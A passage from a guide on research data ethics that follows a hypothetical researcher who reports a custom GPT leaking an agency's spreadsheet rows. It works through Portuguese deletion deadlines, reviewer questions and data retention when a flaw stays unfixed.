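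Hashing can also miss leaks that are not exact copies. Changing one character changes the whole hash, and chatbots often reword what they repeat. If the model had added a country code to a phone number, the hashes would not match, although the leak was real. The researcher can reduce such failures by putting every number in the same format before hashing it.

### From a report in March to questions in August

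Suppose the researcher works in Portugal, tests the agency's chatbot on 2 March 2026, and reports the leak on 3 March to OpenAI, the agency and the national cybersecurity authority. On 5 March the agency confirms that a masked fragment matches its spreadsheet and that it has changed the password. The researcher has already deleted all but the first few characters of the password and could now delete the rows too, but keeps them, as many researchers would, in case OpenAI asks for more.

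OpenAI fixes the flaw on 20 April and tells the researcher the same day. The researcher tests the fix on their own custom GPT with an invented file, so the retest collects no new personal data.

Under Portugal's exemption, the researcher must delete the data within ten days of the fix. Woolslayer's summary of the law doesn't include how those days are counted, which affects the deadline.

- If 20 April is the first day, the period ends on 29 April.
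- If counting starts the day after the fix, which is the general rule in Portugal's Civil Code, it ends on 30 April.
- If only working days count, it ends on 5 May, because 1 May is a public holiday.

The last reading is plausible, since SRS Legal's *Newsletter TMT* (2026) gives the deadlines for companies to register under the same decree-law in working days. But a researcher has no reason to rely on the longest reading, and should delete the data by 29 April.

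The start date is also a problem, because the decree-law took effect on 3 April, a month after the report. Portuguese criminal law generally lets people benefit from a later law that decriminalizes what they did, so the exemption may still protect this researcher. They would want a lawyer to confirm this, and should meet all of the exemption's conditions in the meantime.

The researcher has about a week before deletion to prepare for questions. They record that there were three rows and what types of data each contained, and prepare the masked example. They hash the phone numbers with a key and give the key to the agency. They also ask the agency for a short signed letter stating that there were three rows, that the rows were genuine, and that the researcher may show the letter to reviewers. The colleague then checks the deletion against the inventory and signs the log.

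In August the reviewers ask three questions. The first is whether the model might have invented the rows, which the researcher can answer with the agency's letter. The second is whether the attack works on other chatbots, and the researcher can point to the tests on their own GPTs before the fix. The third is whether any of the free-text notes mentioned a disability, which would make the leak more serious. The researcher doesn't know, because they recorded only "note, fourteen words".

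This is a real but small loss, because the paper's claim that files leak does not depend on the answer. The researcher could ask the agency to look at the three notes, which it still has. Keeping the rows for four more months would have saved one email, but the researcher would have held three strangers' details for that time and probably lost the legal exemption.

Under the NCSC's model policy, the latest date would have been 20 May, also well before the reviews. Neither rule allows enough time for academic publishing, so a team has to get any answers it needs from the raw data before the deadline.

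### If nobody fixes the flaw

A deletion deadline counted from the date of the fix never arrives if the problem is never fixed. Some companies decline to act, and the NCSC's toolkit includes a category for closed reports that contain useful information about a problem the company is not going to repair. Other reports get no answer. For memorised training data, there may be no complete repair.

In that case, the researcher should apply the other half of the NCSC's rule and ask whether they still need the data. They usually don't, because as long as the flaw is open they can demonstrate it again with an invented file in their own chatbot. The candidates' rows are therefore less useful as proof than they would be after a repair. A company that changes its mind a year later will learn as much from a new demonstration as from the old rows.

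The researcher should also set a deadline for deleting the rows, counted from the date of the report, and tell the company what it is. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* offers a convenient model, since the centre generally aims to publish 45 days after its first attempt to contact a company, with some room for negotiation. Under that model, the deadline for a report sent on 3 March would be 17 April. The rows should be gone before publication at the latest, because an article about an open flaw will attract people who want the data, and they could look for it on the researcher's computer.

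Keeping the data past that date should require a written reason and a new date. A company's failure to reply isn't enough, since the researcher can keep writing to it without the data. A better reason would be that the agency is ignoring the leak, the spreadsheet contains the address of someone in danger, and the data-protection authority has asked for proof. The researcher can then send the authority the proof through a secure channel, confirm that it arrived, and delete the original.
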